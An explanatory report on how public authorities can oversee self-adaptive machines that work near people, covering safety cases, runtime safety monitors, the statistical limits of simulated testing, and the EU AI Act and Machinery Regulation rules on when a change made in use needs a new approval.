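# Public oversight of self-adaptive systems that work closely with people

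## What is a self-adaptive system, and why is it hard to regulate?

A self-adaptive system is a machine or piece of software that changes its own behaviour or settings while in use, with little or no human help, to cope with changing conditions. Examples include a website that rents extra servers when traffic rises and a delivery robot that changes its camera settings when it starts to rain. Software researchers have worked on such systems since the late 1990s, at first mainly to relieve human operators of routine work. Cars, medical devices and factory machines must meet legal requirements before they can be sold, and public authorities worry that a product that keeps changing can become different from the version that passed the check.

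### Two principles and a loop

Researchers do not agree on one definition of a self-adaptive system. A widely used one, from Weyns's *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020), has two principles, and later papers such as *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still start from it. The external principle describes what an onlooker can see, which is a system that handles changes and uncertainties in its surroundings, in itself and in its goals, on its own or with minimal human intervention. The internal principle is that the system is built from two distinct parts, a managed system that does the work its users want and a managing system that watches the managed system and changes its settings.

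A product must satisfy both principles, and the internal one rules out many systems. For instance, Weyns excludes groups of simple agents that only adjust to one another, unless somebody adds a separate managing part. This distinction is more useful to engineers than to regulators, because how the designers divided the software doesn't matter to a pedestrian whom the product injures.

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes a hypothetical robot that carries parcels along city pavements. To stay off the road, the robot has to find the edges of the pavement and work out its position between them. Pavements differ from city to city, wear out, and get patched with new materials. If a city paints some kerbs bright red to mark no-stopping zones, the robot may no longer recognise the edge, and on a busy street it could drive into traffic. The managed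 system is everything that steers, finds edges and delivers. The managing system can switch the edge-finding software between several profiles, each tuned to a type of pavement or weather. Each profile is an adaptation option, which is a configuration the managing system can choose.

Most designs arrange the managing system as a loop of four functions around a shared store of knowledge. Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, traces the scheme to IBM in 2005. In the parcel robot, the monitor function would record the state of the robot and the street, such as how often the edge finder loses the kerb and whether it is raining, and update a model of the current state in the knowledge store. The analyse function would compare that state with the adaptation goals. Diemert and Weber give the robot a goal of two deliveries per operating hour. If the robot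 misses this goal because it keeps stopping when it cannot see the kerb, the analyse function would draw up adaptation options. The plan function would pick the best option and work out a safe route from the old configuration to the new one, which may mean waiting until the robot stands still. The execute function would make the change. The loop would then repeat, and monitoring would show whether deliveries had increased.

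The goal in that example is about deliveries, so the system checks that the new profile is safe for people on the pavement only if its designers wrote safety into the goals or built in the check elsewhere. According to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), designers have largely left estimated risk out of these decisions. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in 2024, adds a fifth function, "Legitimate", between planning and execution. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) explains that this function verifies that a plan is safe before the robot acts on it.

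### Adaptation and autonomy

Diemert and Weber treat autonomy and self-adaptation as separate dimensions, though people often confuse them. An adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive despite having very little autonomy, while a parcel robot that crosses a city unaided on one fixed configuration has plenty of autonomy but is not self-adaptive. Self-adaptation does require some autonomy, at least enough for the system to decide when to change its settings.

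EU law also distinguishes autonomy from adaptiveness, but it uses "adaptiveness" in a narrower sense. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as necessary and adaptiveness as optional. They equate adaptiveness with self-learning that lets behaviour change in use. On that reading, a parcel robot that only switches among stored profiles is self-adaptive in Weyns's sense but not adaptive in the Act's sense. It may well fall under the Act anyway, because the definition does not require adaptiveness. But an engineer and a lawyer discussing "adaptive" products may have different products in mind.

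### Four ways in which behaviour changes after release

Switching among stored settings is the mildest form of self-adaptation. The developer loads the robot with profiles for brick, asphalt, rain and snow, and the robot picks one. Every profile exists at the time of approval, so an assessor can test each of them. The robot's choice of profile has to be tested separately, since a profile that works well on snow may work poorly on dry ground.

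When retuning within limits, the managing system selects from a range instead of a list. For example, it might set the robot's speed anywhere between a minimum and a maximum that the developer fixed. Such a range can contain infinitely many adaptation options, and Diemert and Weber see no reason why a developer could not show beforehand that all of them are safe. The evidence would have to cover the range as a whole, because nobody can test infinitely many speeds one by one.

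Learning in use means that the system changes a model's parameters using data gathered after release, without a new release by the maker. A robot that passes enough red kerbs might adjust its edge finder until it recognises them. The adjusted edge finder did not exist when the robot was approved. Diemert and Weber argue that the role of learning matters more than its presence. If learning only improves the choice among settings that the developer has already shown to be safe, it can make the robot slower or less reliable but not unsafe. If learning generates new settings, nobody has checked them in advance. The claim about already-safe settings holds only if each one is safe throughout the robot's operational domain, meaning all the places, weather and other conditions in which it is supposed to work. For example, a setting that is safe only on dry ground becomes dangerous when learning selects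 it on wet ground.

A maker's update is a change that the developer prepares and sends out. For example, after a month of trouble with red kerbs, the developer might train a better edge finder, test it and install it on every robot overnight. This is not self-adaptation, and Weyns calls changes that people make to the goals or to the managing system "evolution". In practice, updates and self-adaptation mix, because an update can widen the range within which the robot retunes itself.

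### What industry uses

The largest survey of practice, now several years old, is *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers invited 355 practitioners from their own networks between November 2020 and July 2022. They received 184 valid replies, 100 of them from people who had worked with a self-adaptive system. The survey therefore covers systems that change themselves, and few, if any, that change only through their maker's updates. The systems were used mainly to optimise performance and automate tasks. Among respondents' descriptions of systems they knew, 33 involved auto-scaling (adding or removing computing capacity as demand changes) and 28 involved auto-tuning. Learning was less common, accounting for 12 of the 73 methods that respondents named for analysing a system's condition.

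Few respondents trusted the loop to run without people. Nineteen said that most of their organisation's solutions were fully automated, 31 said semi-automated and 47 reported a mixture. One described a system as "fully-automated till first incident". When asked how they came to trust what they built, respondents mentioned extensive testing 58 times, monitoring during operation 27 times and human supervision 22 times. They mentioned verification three times, although academics in the field study it extensively.

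Of the 100 respondents, 52 had encountered risks at least sometimes when engineering these systems, and 48 rarely or never had. The risks they named were mostly ones that concern operators. They mentioned faults such as wrong results and misconfiguration most often, 20 times, and threats to safety and security four times, less often than increased cost. One respondent's answer still deserves a regulator's attention. This person had seen a series of automatic changes, each acceptable by itself, cause an outage worse than the original problem.

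These figures are weak evidence about products that work next to people. Much of the sample ran cloud and server software, with a few exceptions such as railway safety equipment and a robot that feeds mink. The researchers also drew the sample from their own contacts, so it cannot show how common anything is. Older figures help even less. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a 2019 survey, dominated by the space industry, in which only 12% of the autonomous systems used machine learning, a share that is now out of date.

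Newer evidence is closer to the subject but comes from a very small study. In *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026) worked with 16 practitioners and project researchers on four self-adaptive systems: a fleet of mobile robots, an arm that takes laptops apart, a factory robot that shares space and tasks with people, and a research ship. The participants tried a design-stage tool that uses a language model to list what could go wrong. Ten of the 16 gave its overall usefulness one of the top two marks. The four people assigned to the factory robot disagreed widely, with ratings from 1 to 5. The study shows that engineers are building self-adaptive robots to work among people, but not how many are on the market.

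None of these surveys counts how many products on sale change in each way. Switching and retuning appear to be common in server software. For regulated products such as cars and medical devices, most of the evidence concerns updates from the manufacturer, and learning during use near people remains poorly documented. Anyone who applies findings about updated products to self-changing ones is making an inference and should say so.

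### Three kinds of close contact

Some people only share space with the system. Pedestrians did not choose the parcel robot and had no training for it. Factory workers usually have some training, but the factory robot in the 2026 study poses another risk because its developers want it to adjust its safety measures, as well as its behaviour, in real time. A bad setting can make a robot hit someone, whereas in ordinary software it might only slow down a web page.

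Other people supervise the system. Weyns describes two situations in which a managing system may involve a human operator: when it cannot find a configuration that meets the goals in the time available, and when it has detected a possible threat and needs permission to reconfigure. Practitioners seem to want a similarly limited role for people. In *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) drew on an earlier batch of the industry survey and concluded that people should oversee adaptation but not take part in every decision, because that would make them a bottleneck.

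The third group receives treatment or help from the system. Weyns's running example, a teaching case rather than a product, is a health service for patients at home. It samples their vital signs, and a medical service analyses the readings and may change a dose, order a new drug or send staff in an emergency. Changing the dose is the managed system's normal work, not adaptation. Adaptation happens when the managing system replaces one outside supplier of the medical service with another to keep failures below a threshold and costs low. The patient sees the new dose but cannot tell that a different supplier's software calculated it.

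### Approval at one moment

An approval is based on evidence about a product at the time it was examined. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system may give different results for the same inputs after it adapts. A test report records results for given inputs, so it can no longer match how the robot behaves even if nobody has modified it. Two robots of the same model that learn in different districts may also come to behave differently, although a single approval covers both.

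Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, observe that self-adaptation blurs the distinction between what engineers do before release and what the system does in operation. Product approval depends heavily on that distinction. In the second stage of their survey, more than 70% of the 51 researchers believed that engineers can build self-adaptive systems to cope with changes nobody anticipated. They may be right, but an authority cannot test a response to a change nobody has thought of, and the researchers' belief is weak evidence that the response will be safe.

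Forbidding adaptation does not solve the problem. A robot that cannot adapt will still meet the red kerb, and its approval becomes outdated because the street has changed. Diemert and Weber consider the usual remedy, which is to restrict the operational domain, for example to fair weather and a selection of downtown streets. This reduces the uncertainty but makes the robot much less useful, and the city can still repaint its kerbs. An authority therefore has to weigh the risk of adaptation against the risk of a product that no longer fits its surroundings.

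Gradual change is harder to catch than sudden change. Hezavehi points out that adaptations tend to serve one goal and may each slightly harm others, and that this harm can accumulate until the system has moved well away from what its owners wanted. In the parcel robot, a series of small adjustments to increase deliveries per hour could reduce the distance it keeps from pedestrians, without any one of them being large enough to alarm anyone. A maker's update normally comes with a version number and a person who signed it off, whereas a change by the managing system may leave a log entry if the designers provided for one.

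### Who is involved, and what requirements engineering does

Lawmakers set the duties, and a public authority, such as a vehicle, medicines or market surveillance agency, approves, inspects or restricts products. The developer, called the "provider" in the AI Act and the "manufacturer" in product law, builds the system and is responsible for it. The deployer puts it to use, and for the parcel robot that would be a courier firm. The check before sale is called the conformity assessment. For some products, the law requires an outside assessment body, an independent organisation that examines the product or the developer's files. For others, the developer does the assessment itself. The developer understands how the loop works and the courier firm can observe the robot on the streets, but the authority mostly sees documents. In some industries these include a safety case, which is a structured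 argument that the system is acceptably safe. When the robot changes itself, someone also has to judge whether the result is a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment.

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, writing down, checking and maintaining what a system must do. For a robot, that includes functions, such as navigation, and qualities, such as safety and speed of response. No managing system can check a duty like "do not endanger pedestrians" in that form. Weyns insists that adaptation goals be machine-readable. In one of the book's exercises, the goal for the health service is that failures must not exceed 10% of calls, averaged over 100 calls. A requirement that the system can check while it runs is called a runtime requirement. Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues report that engineers still struggle to settle conflicts between speed, energy use and safety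 while a robot is working, to trace a high-level requirement through successive adaptations, and to update requirements at runtime without losing the safety guarantees. The first job on their roadmap is to find out from users and other affected people what the robot should do.

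## How can a developer show that a system stays safe after it changes itself?

ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, already requires carmakers to write a safety case, which argues that a product is acceptably safe. Developers have traditionally finished the safety case before release and left it unchanged afterwards. For a self-adaptive system, the argument also has to cover configurations that the system will choose later. Diemert and Weber therefore start by defining an adaptation option as safe if applying it neither puts the managed system into a hazardous state nor contributes to one. The process of switching to the new configuration must also be safe.

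One classification sorts adaptations into four types, depending on whether the change affects safety and how much the developer can show before release. A product may adapt in several ways, each of which needs its own classification. The evidence on how well developers can argue that a system stays safe after it changes itself comes almost entirely from worked examples and simulations, not from products on sale.

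### One water heater, four types

Diemert and Weber illustrate the types with an imaginary water heater. Its controller sets the heating power by comparing the water temperature with the temperature the operator has asked for, and three numbers called gains determine how strongly it reacts. The managing system may change the gains. Its goal is for the outflow to reach the new temperature in less than 60 seconds when the operator asks for hotter water. The hazard is outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. The goal and the hazard conflict because a controller that heats harder is also more likely to overshoot.

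**Type 0** adaptations do not affect the safety functions. In the heater, the developer can achieve this with a safety monitor, a separate device that only detects danger and responds to it. If the outflow passes 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds, however the managing system has changed the gains. The developer has to argue that no change of gains can impair the monitor, and that the monitor measures the temperature reliably and reacts in time. The developer completes this argument before release, and it does not change afterwards. Some systems can achieve the same separation without a monitor. For example, a parcel robot could adapt its voice interface to local accents without affecting safety if the interface ran on a separate computer and network from the steering.

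**Type I** adaptations do affect safety functions, but the developer has defined every option in advance and shown that each is safe throughout the operational domain. The heater now has ten stored settings, and analysis and simulation have shown that none of them lets the outflow exceed 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. The developer must argue that the managing system can apply only these ten, that each is safe wherever the heater may be installed, and that switching between them is safe. Here too the safety case stays fixed. Covering every installation site is the difficult part, because a setting that is safe for every water supply will probably be conservative.

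**Type II** adaptations relax that demand. The heater still has ten settings, but each is safe only for certain inflow temperatures and flow rates. It leaves the factory on setting 1, which is cautious and safe for a wide range of supplies. Suppose somebody installs it in a northern town. Setting 9 has large gains and suits fast-flowing water colder than 2 °C. The managing system measures the inflow for an extended period and switches to setting 9 only when the statistics show with high confidence that the water is consistently that fast and cold. It then adds the new conditions and the measurements that justified the switch to the part of the safety case that it stores.

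From then on, the safety case holds only for fast, cold water. The developer therefore also has to argue that the conditions hold when the system applies a setting, and that the system either copes safely if they stop holding or is very unlikely to face that situation. For a heater in a northern town, the conditions may stop holding in spring. Diemert and Weber also require every Type II change to tighten the conditions. Read literally, this rules out returning to setting 1 when the water warms up, though that would be sensible. Presumably the return would count as part of coping safely.

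**Type III** adaptations use options that nobody defined before release. The heater's controller is now a neural network, and the managing system can change its weights and the number and size of its layers. There are too many possible networks to check in advance, so the managing system runs each candidate through simulated scenarios that test for dangerous behaviour. If the candidate passes, the managing system installs it and adds the results to the safety case.

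Before release, the developer of a Type III system can argue only that the system is reasonably safe on the evidence available, for example from extensive simulation. The developer must also argue that the run-time test is suitable despite its limits, and show that the managing system never installs a candidate that failed it. After a change, the system must detect and respond to warning signs. It does this using safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. The heater's indicator is the time that the outflow spends within 5% of the temperature limit (above 85.5 °C). If this exceeds 60 seconds in the past hour, the heater resets its controller.

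That indicator would detect a network that runs slightly too hot for a while, but not one that runs safely for weeks and then jumps from 80 °C to 95 °C, because the hazard takes 2 seconds to occur and the indicator needs 60 seconds to react. Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend the simple safety monitor for a real heater. They intend the more elaborate types for products such as the parcel robot, where an independent monitor may not be feasible.

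### What a thousand simulated trials can prove

A Type III argument depends heavily on the run-time test, so it is worth calculating how much such a test can establish. Suppose that a candidate network fails in a fraction p of trials. If the trials are independent, it passes 1,000 in a row with probability (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual level of confidence:

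(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. A network that fails three times in 1,000 would still pass the whole test one time in twenty. If each trial represents one shower and a household takes three a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about three dangerous showers a year. To lower the bound to one in a million, the managing system would need about three million trials without a failure for every candidate.

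The calculation also assumes that the managing system tests a single candidate, but a system looking for improvements will test many. Suppose it tries 100 networks that all have a true failure rate of 0.3%. About five will pass by luck, and the system will install one of them. To keep the chance of this mistake at 5%, it would have to run about 2,500 trials on each network instead of 1,000, or retest the winner on fresh scenarios.

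More trials do not help if they differ from real use. The heater's scenarios are designed to provoke trouble, which helps find faults, but they are not a random sample of showers and so cannot give a failure rate. The simulator may also leave something out. For example, it might not model air in the pipes. If air disturbs the temperature sensor in 1% of real showers, a network that overheats every time this happens has a failure rate of at least 1%, more than three times the bound, and another million simulated trials would not reveal it.

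*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 requirements on matters such as collision avoidance and contact force. The engineers tested the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed, and found that requirements which had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. The arm was autonomous, not self-adaptive, but a self-adaptive arm would depend on the same kind of simulator.

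The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends combining mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. A developer can use all three before release. But a heater in somebody's basement cannot try out a candidate network on a physical test rig, so most of the evidence that a Type III change is safe has to come from simulation.

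### Safety cases that the system completes in use

Types II and III need a safety case that changes with the system. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a seven-stage method for producing such a case. The first five stages take place before the system starts work.

The developer first builds mathematical models of the managing system and of whatever it controls, leaving blanks for facts that can only be measured during operation, such as how fast a sensor delivers data. Second, the developer uses a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, to verify that the managing system cannot get stuck and can always fall back on a safe mode. Third, the developer writes a partial safety case with this evidence in it and placeholders for the rest. Fourth, the developer assembles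 the managing system from the verified models and a tested software platform, and the fifth stage is to install everything. In the sixth stage, once the system is running, the managing system fills in the blanks from its measurements, calculates which configurations meet the requirements, and switches configuration if necessary. In the seventh, it puts the results into the safety case's placeholders, so that each configuration has its own version of the safety case, which an auditor can examine later.

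The researchers tried the method on two prototypes. One was an underwater vehicle that had to take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres while using no more than 120 joules for its sensors. If it found no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it had to stop. In a simulated mission, one of its three sensors slowed from four measurements a second to one. The managing system compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, replaced the slow sensor with another and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. With fixed settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres. The other prototype was a currency-trading system that chose between two suppliers for each of six services and skipped the trade if it found no acceptable combination in time.

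Calinescu and colleagues confirmed that the managing system chose the right configuration in all the scenarios. They also ran the vehicle with random energy and cost values, 30 times for each number of sensors from three to six. The managing system found a valid configuration whenever one existed and stopped when none did. The checks during operation took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the basic trading system, which is uncomfortably close to the 2-second limit. Because the time grows exponentially with the size of the system, the researchers considered this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations, far fewer than the heater's neural network has.

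This is good evidence that the method can work, but weak evidence that it keeps people safe. The faults were simulated, and the inventors evaluated the method themselves, assuming that the controlled system and its requirements were correct. Diemert and Weber observe that the trials mainly concerned reliability and performance. The vehicle also doesn't fit neatly into their types, because its developer listed all the options before release but left the system to evaluate most of the requirements during use.

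Newer work focuses on what should happen to the safety case when the evidence becomes unfavorable. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses safety performance indicators to raise or lower confidence in individual claims. The idea of such indicators comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators that can give warning before anyone is hurt, such as the number of objects the system classifies with low confidence.

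Their method splits confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r good observations and s bad ones, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). They tested it on a simulated car that had to detect traffic cones at roadworks. The monitor took ten camera frames at a time and counted a frame as bad if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 in the indicator, while seven good and three bad ones give 0.58. The rule for updating confidence in the claim itself is designed so that good frames raise it slowly and bad ones cut it at once. In one run, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and confidence dropped and then recovered slowly.

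In this experiment, only the confidence in the cone detector changed, not the detector itself. A more serious limitation is that the simulator gave the monitor the position of every cone. A car on a real road has no such record of the cones it misses, so its developer would need an indirect indicator of error, such as disagreement between two sensors, and evidence that this indicator tracks the real error.

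*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes reopening a claim in an assurance case when an assumption behind it fails or when confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 0.95. An engineer or a tool would then have to supply new evidence. The paper's example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The researchers have so far implemented only the pre-release part, in which software rewrites parts of the argument when verification results change, so the reopening of claims is still a design.

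*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated ship in conditions outside its operational domain. The managing system recalculates the risk of failure from what it observes, then tries to avoid the most dangerous situations, with an emergency stop if necessary. In 20 variants where a fixed controller broke a requirement, the adaptive one avoided this in 14. That result makes the method look better than it is, because the requirements were extremely lax. One required only that the probability of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations stay below 95%. The experiment shows that a ship could do such calculations while under way, but not that it would be safe.

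Developers also face practical obstacles. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists an overload of operational data, the computation needed to revise arguments automatically, and the lack of common standards for managing evidence that keeps changing.

### The checker is software too

All of these methods require trust in the part that checks the changes instead of the part that changes. If the heater's test program has a bug, the managing system could install a dangerous network and still produce a convincing test record. An assessor would therefore want evidence that the test program works, and perhaps evidence about whatever was used to test that program.

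The usual answer is to end the chain at something simple enough to verify thoroughly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes Simplex, a widely used design for this. It has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software safely while a system was running. It can therefore protect against a bad update from the maker as well as a bad self-adaptation.

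In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) favour the same design because complete verification of realistic learning systems is still not possible. The learned controller keeps control only while the monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. Otherwise the safe controller takes over and brakes, slows down or, in a drone, hovers. This answer is convincing for the heater because engineers can test a thermometer, a threshold and a valve far more thoroughly than a neural network.

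Even a simple monitor needs evidence that it works, including evidence that it reacts fast enough. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) shows that a monitor which takes readings too rarely can miss a rise in risk and hand over to the safe controller too late. If the heater's monitor read the temperature every 3 seconds, it could miss an entire hazard. The interval between readings plus the time needed to shut off the hot water must stay under 2 seconds. Zheng and colleagues note that some safety properties depend on hidden physical states or on future behaviour, so no monitor can check them directly. For example, no sensor can measure a pedestrian's decision to step sideways. They add that a threshold set by testing provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

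An accurate alarm may also be useless if nothing can be done by the time it sounds. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that turn camera images and spoken-style instructions into movements. They returned to many points in each failed attempt and tested whether carrying on or a scripted recovery would have worked. In one set of 66 failures, only 34 had a point where either response was, on a cautious estimate, at least 50% likely to succeed. They also calculated that, when the response to an alarm is to stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure would lose more through unnecessary restarts than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts.

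The arms did not change themselves, and the harm was lost working time rather than injuries. A developer who wants to protect people should tolerate far more false alarms than were tolerated there. But a factory that loses time with every false alarm has a reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor, so an assessor should find out who can adjust it.

Another answer to the objection is to set conservative limits. If the heater's monitor cuts the power at 80 °C instead of 90 °C, a slow or slightly inaccurate monitor still acts in time. This reduces performance, because the heater can no longer supply water at 85 °C. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They present a design that lets the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which engineers normally forbid, and they prove that this preserves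 safety under certain conditions.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address the same loss of performance in another way. In a Simplex design, the high-performance controller may act freely only in states from which the safe controller can certainly recover, and a cautious estimate of those states leaves it little room. Their method recalculates the estimate for current conditions and switches between several safe controllers. In their tests, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Both proposals recover performance by making the checker more complicated, which gives up some of the simplicity that made it a good answer to the objection. An assessor would have to examine the assumptions behind the proofs as well as the test results.

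### The types as risk classes

Diemert and Weber suggest that regulators could use the four types when they grade products by risk. ISO 26262 already assigns levels from A to D, with D for the highest risk. The types would add a separate rating of how uncertain the developer's safety claim is, from Type 0 for the least uncertain to Type III for the most. An authority should assess risk and uncertainty separately, because a Type III change in a toy may matter less than a Type I change in a machine that delivers drugs.

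An authority could use the system's type to decide what to examine. For Type 0, it could focus on the monitor and its independence and largely ignore the adaptation. For Type I, it could test the stored settings and try to force the system to use one that isn't stored. For Type II, it could also change the conditions suddenly, for example by feeding warm water to a heater on setting 9. For Type III, it would have to assess the test procedure instead of the settings, and could require safety performance indicators and an automatic reset. If a failure could kill someone, the authority might refuse to allow Type III adaptation unless an independent monitor protects people.

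Adding such a monitor turns the adaptation into Type 0, so developers would have a reason to build one, but also to claim that it is independent when it is not. If the heater's monitor and controller share a temperature sensor, a fault in that sensor gives both the wrong reading. Type 0 adaptations may therefore deserve the most sceptical inspection, even though they are in the lowest class.

A class can also become outdated. If a city paints its kerbs red, the parcel robot's stored profiles may no longer count as Type I. The types do not determine whether the robot then needs a new approval, which is a legal question.

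The classification is largely untested. Diemert and Weber illustrate it only with the water heater, and they acknowledge that it may lack some types, that the criteria may be hard to apply, and that the obligations may be too light or too heavy. It would make sense for an authority to try it on the files of real products before writing it into rules.

The authority would also have to decide how much risk to accept. According to *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the approving body must accept the risk that remains after the developer's safety work. Some regimes have clear criteria for this, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, while others may need a case-by-case justification. For Type III, the authority would need to set a tolerable failure rate, because without one nobody can tell whether 1,000 trials without a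 failure, or even three million, are enough.

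## When does a change made in use need a new approval?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects legal compliance or changes the system's purpose. A change that a system makes to itself may therefore need no new approval if the developer described and assessed it in advance. The same rule covers the developer's own updates, and most published examples are about those. The literature consists mainly of legal analysis and hypothetical cases, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet and authorities have had no occasion to enforce the rule.

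### The test in the AI Act

The test starts with Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The parcel robot's edge finder infers from camera images where the pavement ends, so it is an AI system. A heater that picks one of ten stored settings by a fixed rule may not be one, even though engineers would call it self-adaptive.

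The system must also be high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that an AI system is high-risk if it serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and EU safety law requires an outside body to assess that product.

An assessor then applies Article 3(23). A change is not a substantial modification if the developer foresaw or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. Any other change is substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or if it alters the intended purpose that the developer assessed. An unforeseen change that does neither, such as a new colour for the robot's status light, needs no new assessment.

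Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, since anything beyond those limits could create new risks.

After a substantial modification, the law treats the product as a new system, but the second assessment may be smaller than the first. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a developer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

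Developers can choose how much change the first assessment covers. A wide assessment needs more evidence at the start but saves work later, much as US change control plans do for medical devices. If the assessment is narrow, even ordinary retraining may fall outside it. Assessors should be wary of wide assessments that lack evidence, because a phrase such as "the robot adapts to its surroundings" can describe almost any change without any specific change having been assessed.

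### Three changes to the parcel robot

The parcel robot probably counts as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped most of the AI Act, including Article 43(4), from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write the Act's main safety requirements into machinery law, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include the exception for planned learning. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which Schnurr describes as similar to the AI Act's. The AI Act's test is therefore a good guide to how the robot's changes would be treated, although it does not directly apply to them.

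Suppose it starts to rain and the robot switches to a stored rain setting. The developer loaded and tested this setting before release, so the first assessment covered the change, and it doesn't need a new one. If the developer instead writes the rain setting a year later and sends it out as an update, the change needs a new assessment unless the first one already covered it or it affects neither the robot's compliance nor its purpose.

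The robot might also learn in use, by measuring how fast passers-by walk and adjusting its own speed limit to match. If the technical documentation describes the learning method and a range of, say, 3 to 6 km/h, and the developer has shown that the robot can stop in time throughout that range, the robot may learn any limit within it. A learned limit of 7 km/h would very likely be a substantial change, because it is outside the range and raises the risk of hitting someone. The case is less clear if the robot learns 6 km/h from commuters outside a station and then makes a delivery to a primary school. The speed is within the range, but the developer can rely on the exception only if the first assessment also considered places like schools.

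Finally, the courier firm might start using the robot to guide blind people to the post office. This is a different purpose from carrying parcels, so it is a substantial modification unless the first assessment included it, even if the code stays the same. The courier firm, until then only the deployer, becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. The amended Act normally requires the original developer to help by supplying technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing.

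Smaller extensions are harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of a company that buys a recruitment tool for entry-level jobs and then uses it for all jobs. The purpose is wider but still recruitment, and the Act has no threshold for when a wider purpose counts as a new one. The rule on changes of purpose also fits poorly when a system takes on a new task by itself, because it is written for changes that somebody decided on.

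The Commission has not settled such cases. It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that these cover only classification, with guidance on obligations to follow. According to Schnurr, guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June, and none appear to have come out by early December 2026. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not count, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does. Another model is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products that defines substantial modification very similarly. Under that guidance, the test is whether a software update opens new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

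### "Self-evolving behaviour" in machinery law

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires outside assessment of some machines that learn. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need this assessment. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use "machine learning approaches" to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the outside body has to assess only the self-evolving system.

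The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out. Intertek argues that the term includes models that developers trained and then froze before release. On this view, a learned safety function is risky because its behaviour came from training rather than explicit programming, and that remains true after training stops. Intertek adds that few deployed systems learn in use, so the category would be nearly empty if it covered only those. The company sells assessments and would gain from the wider reading.

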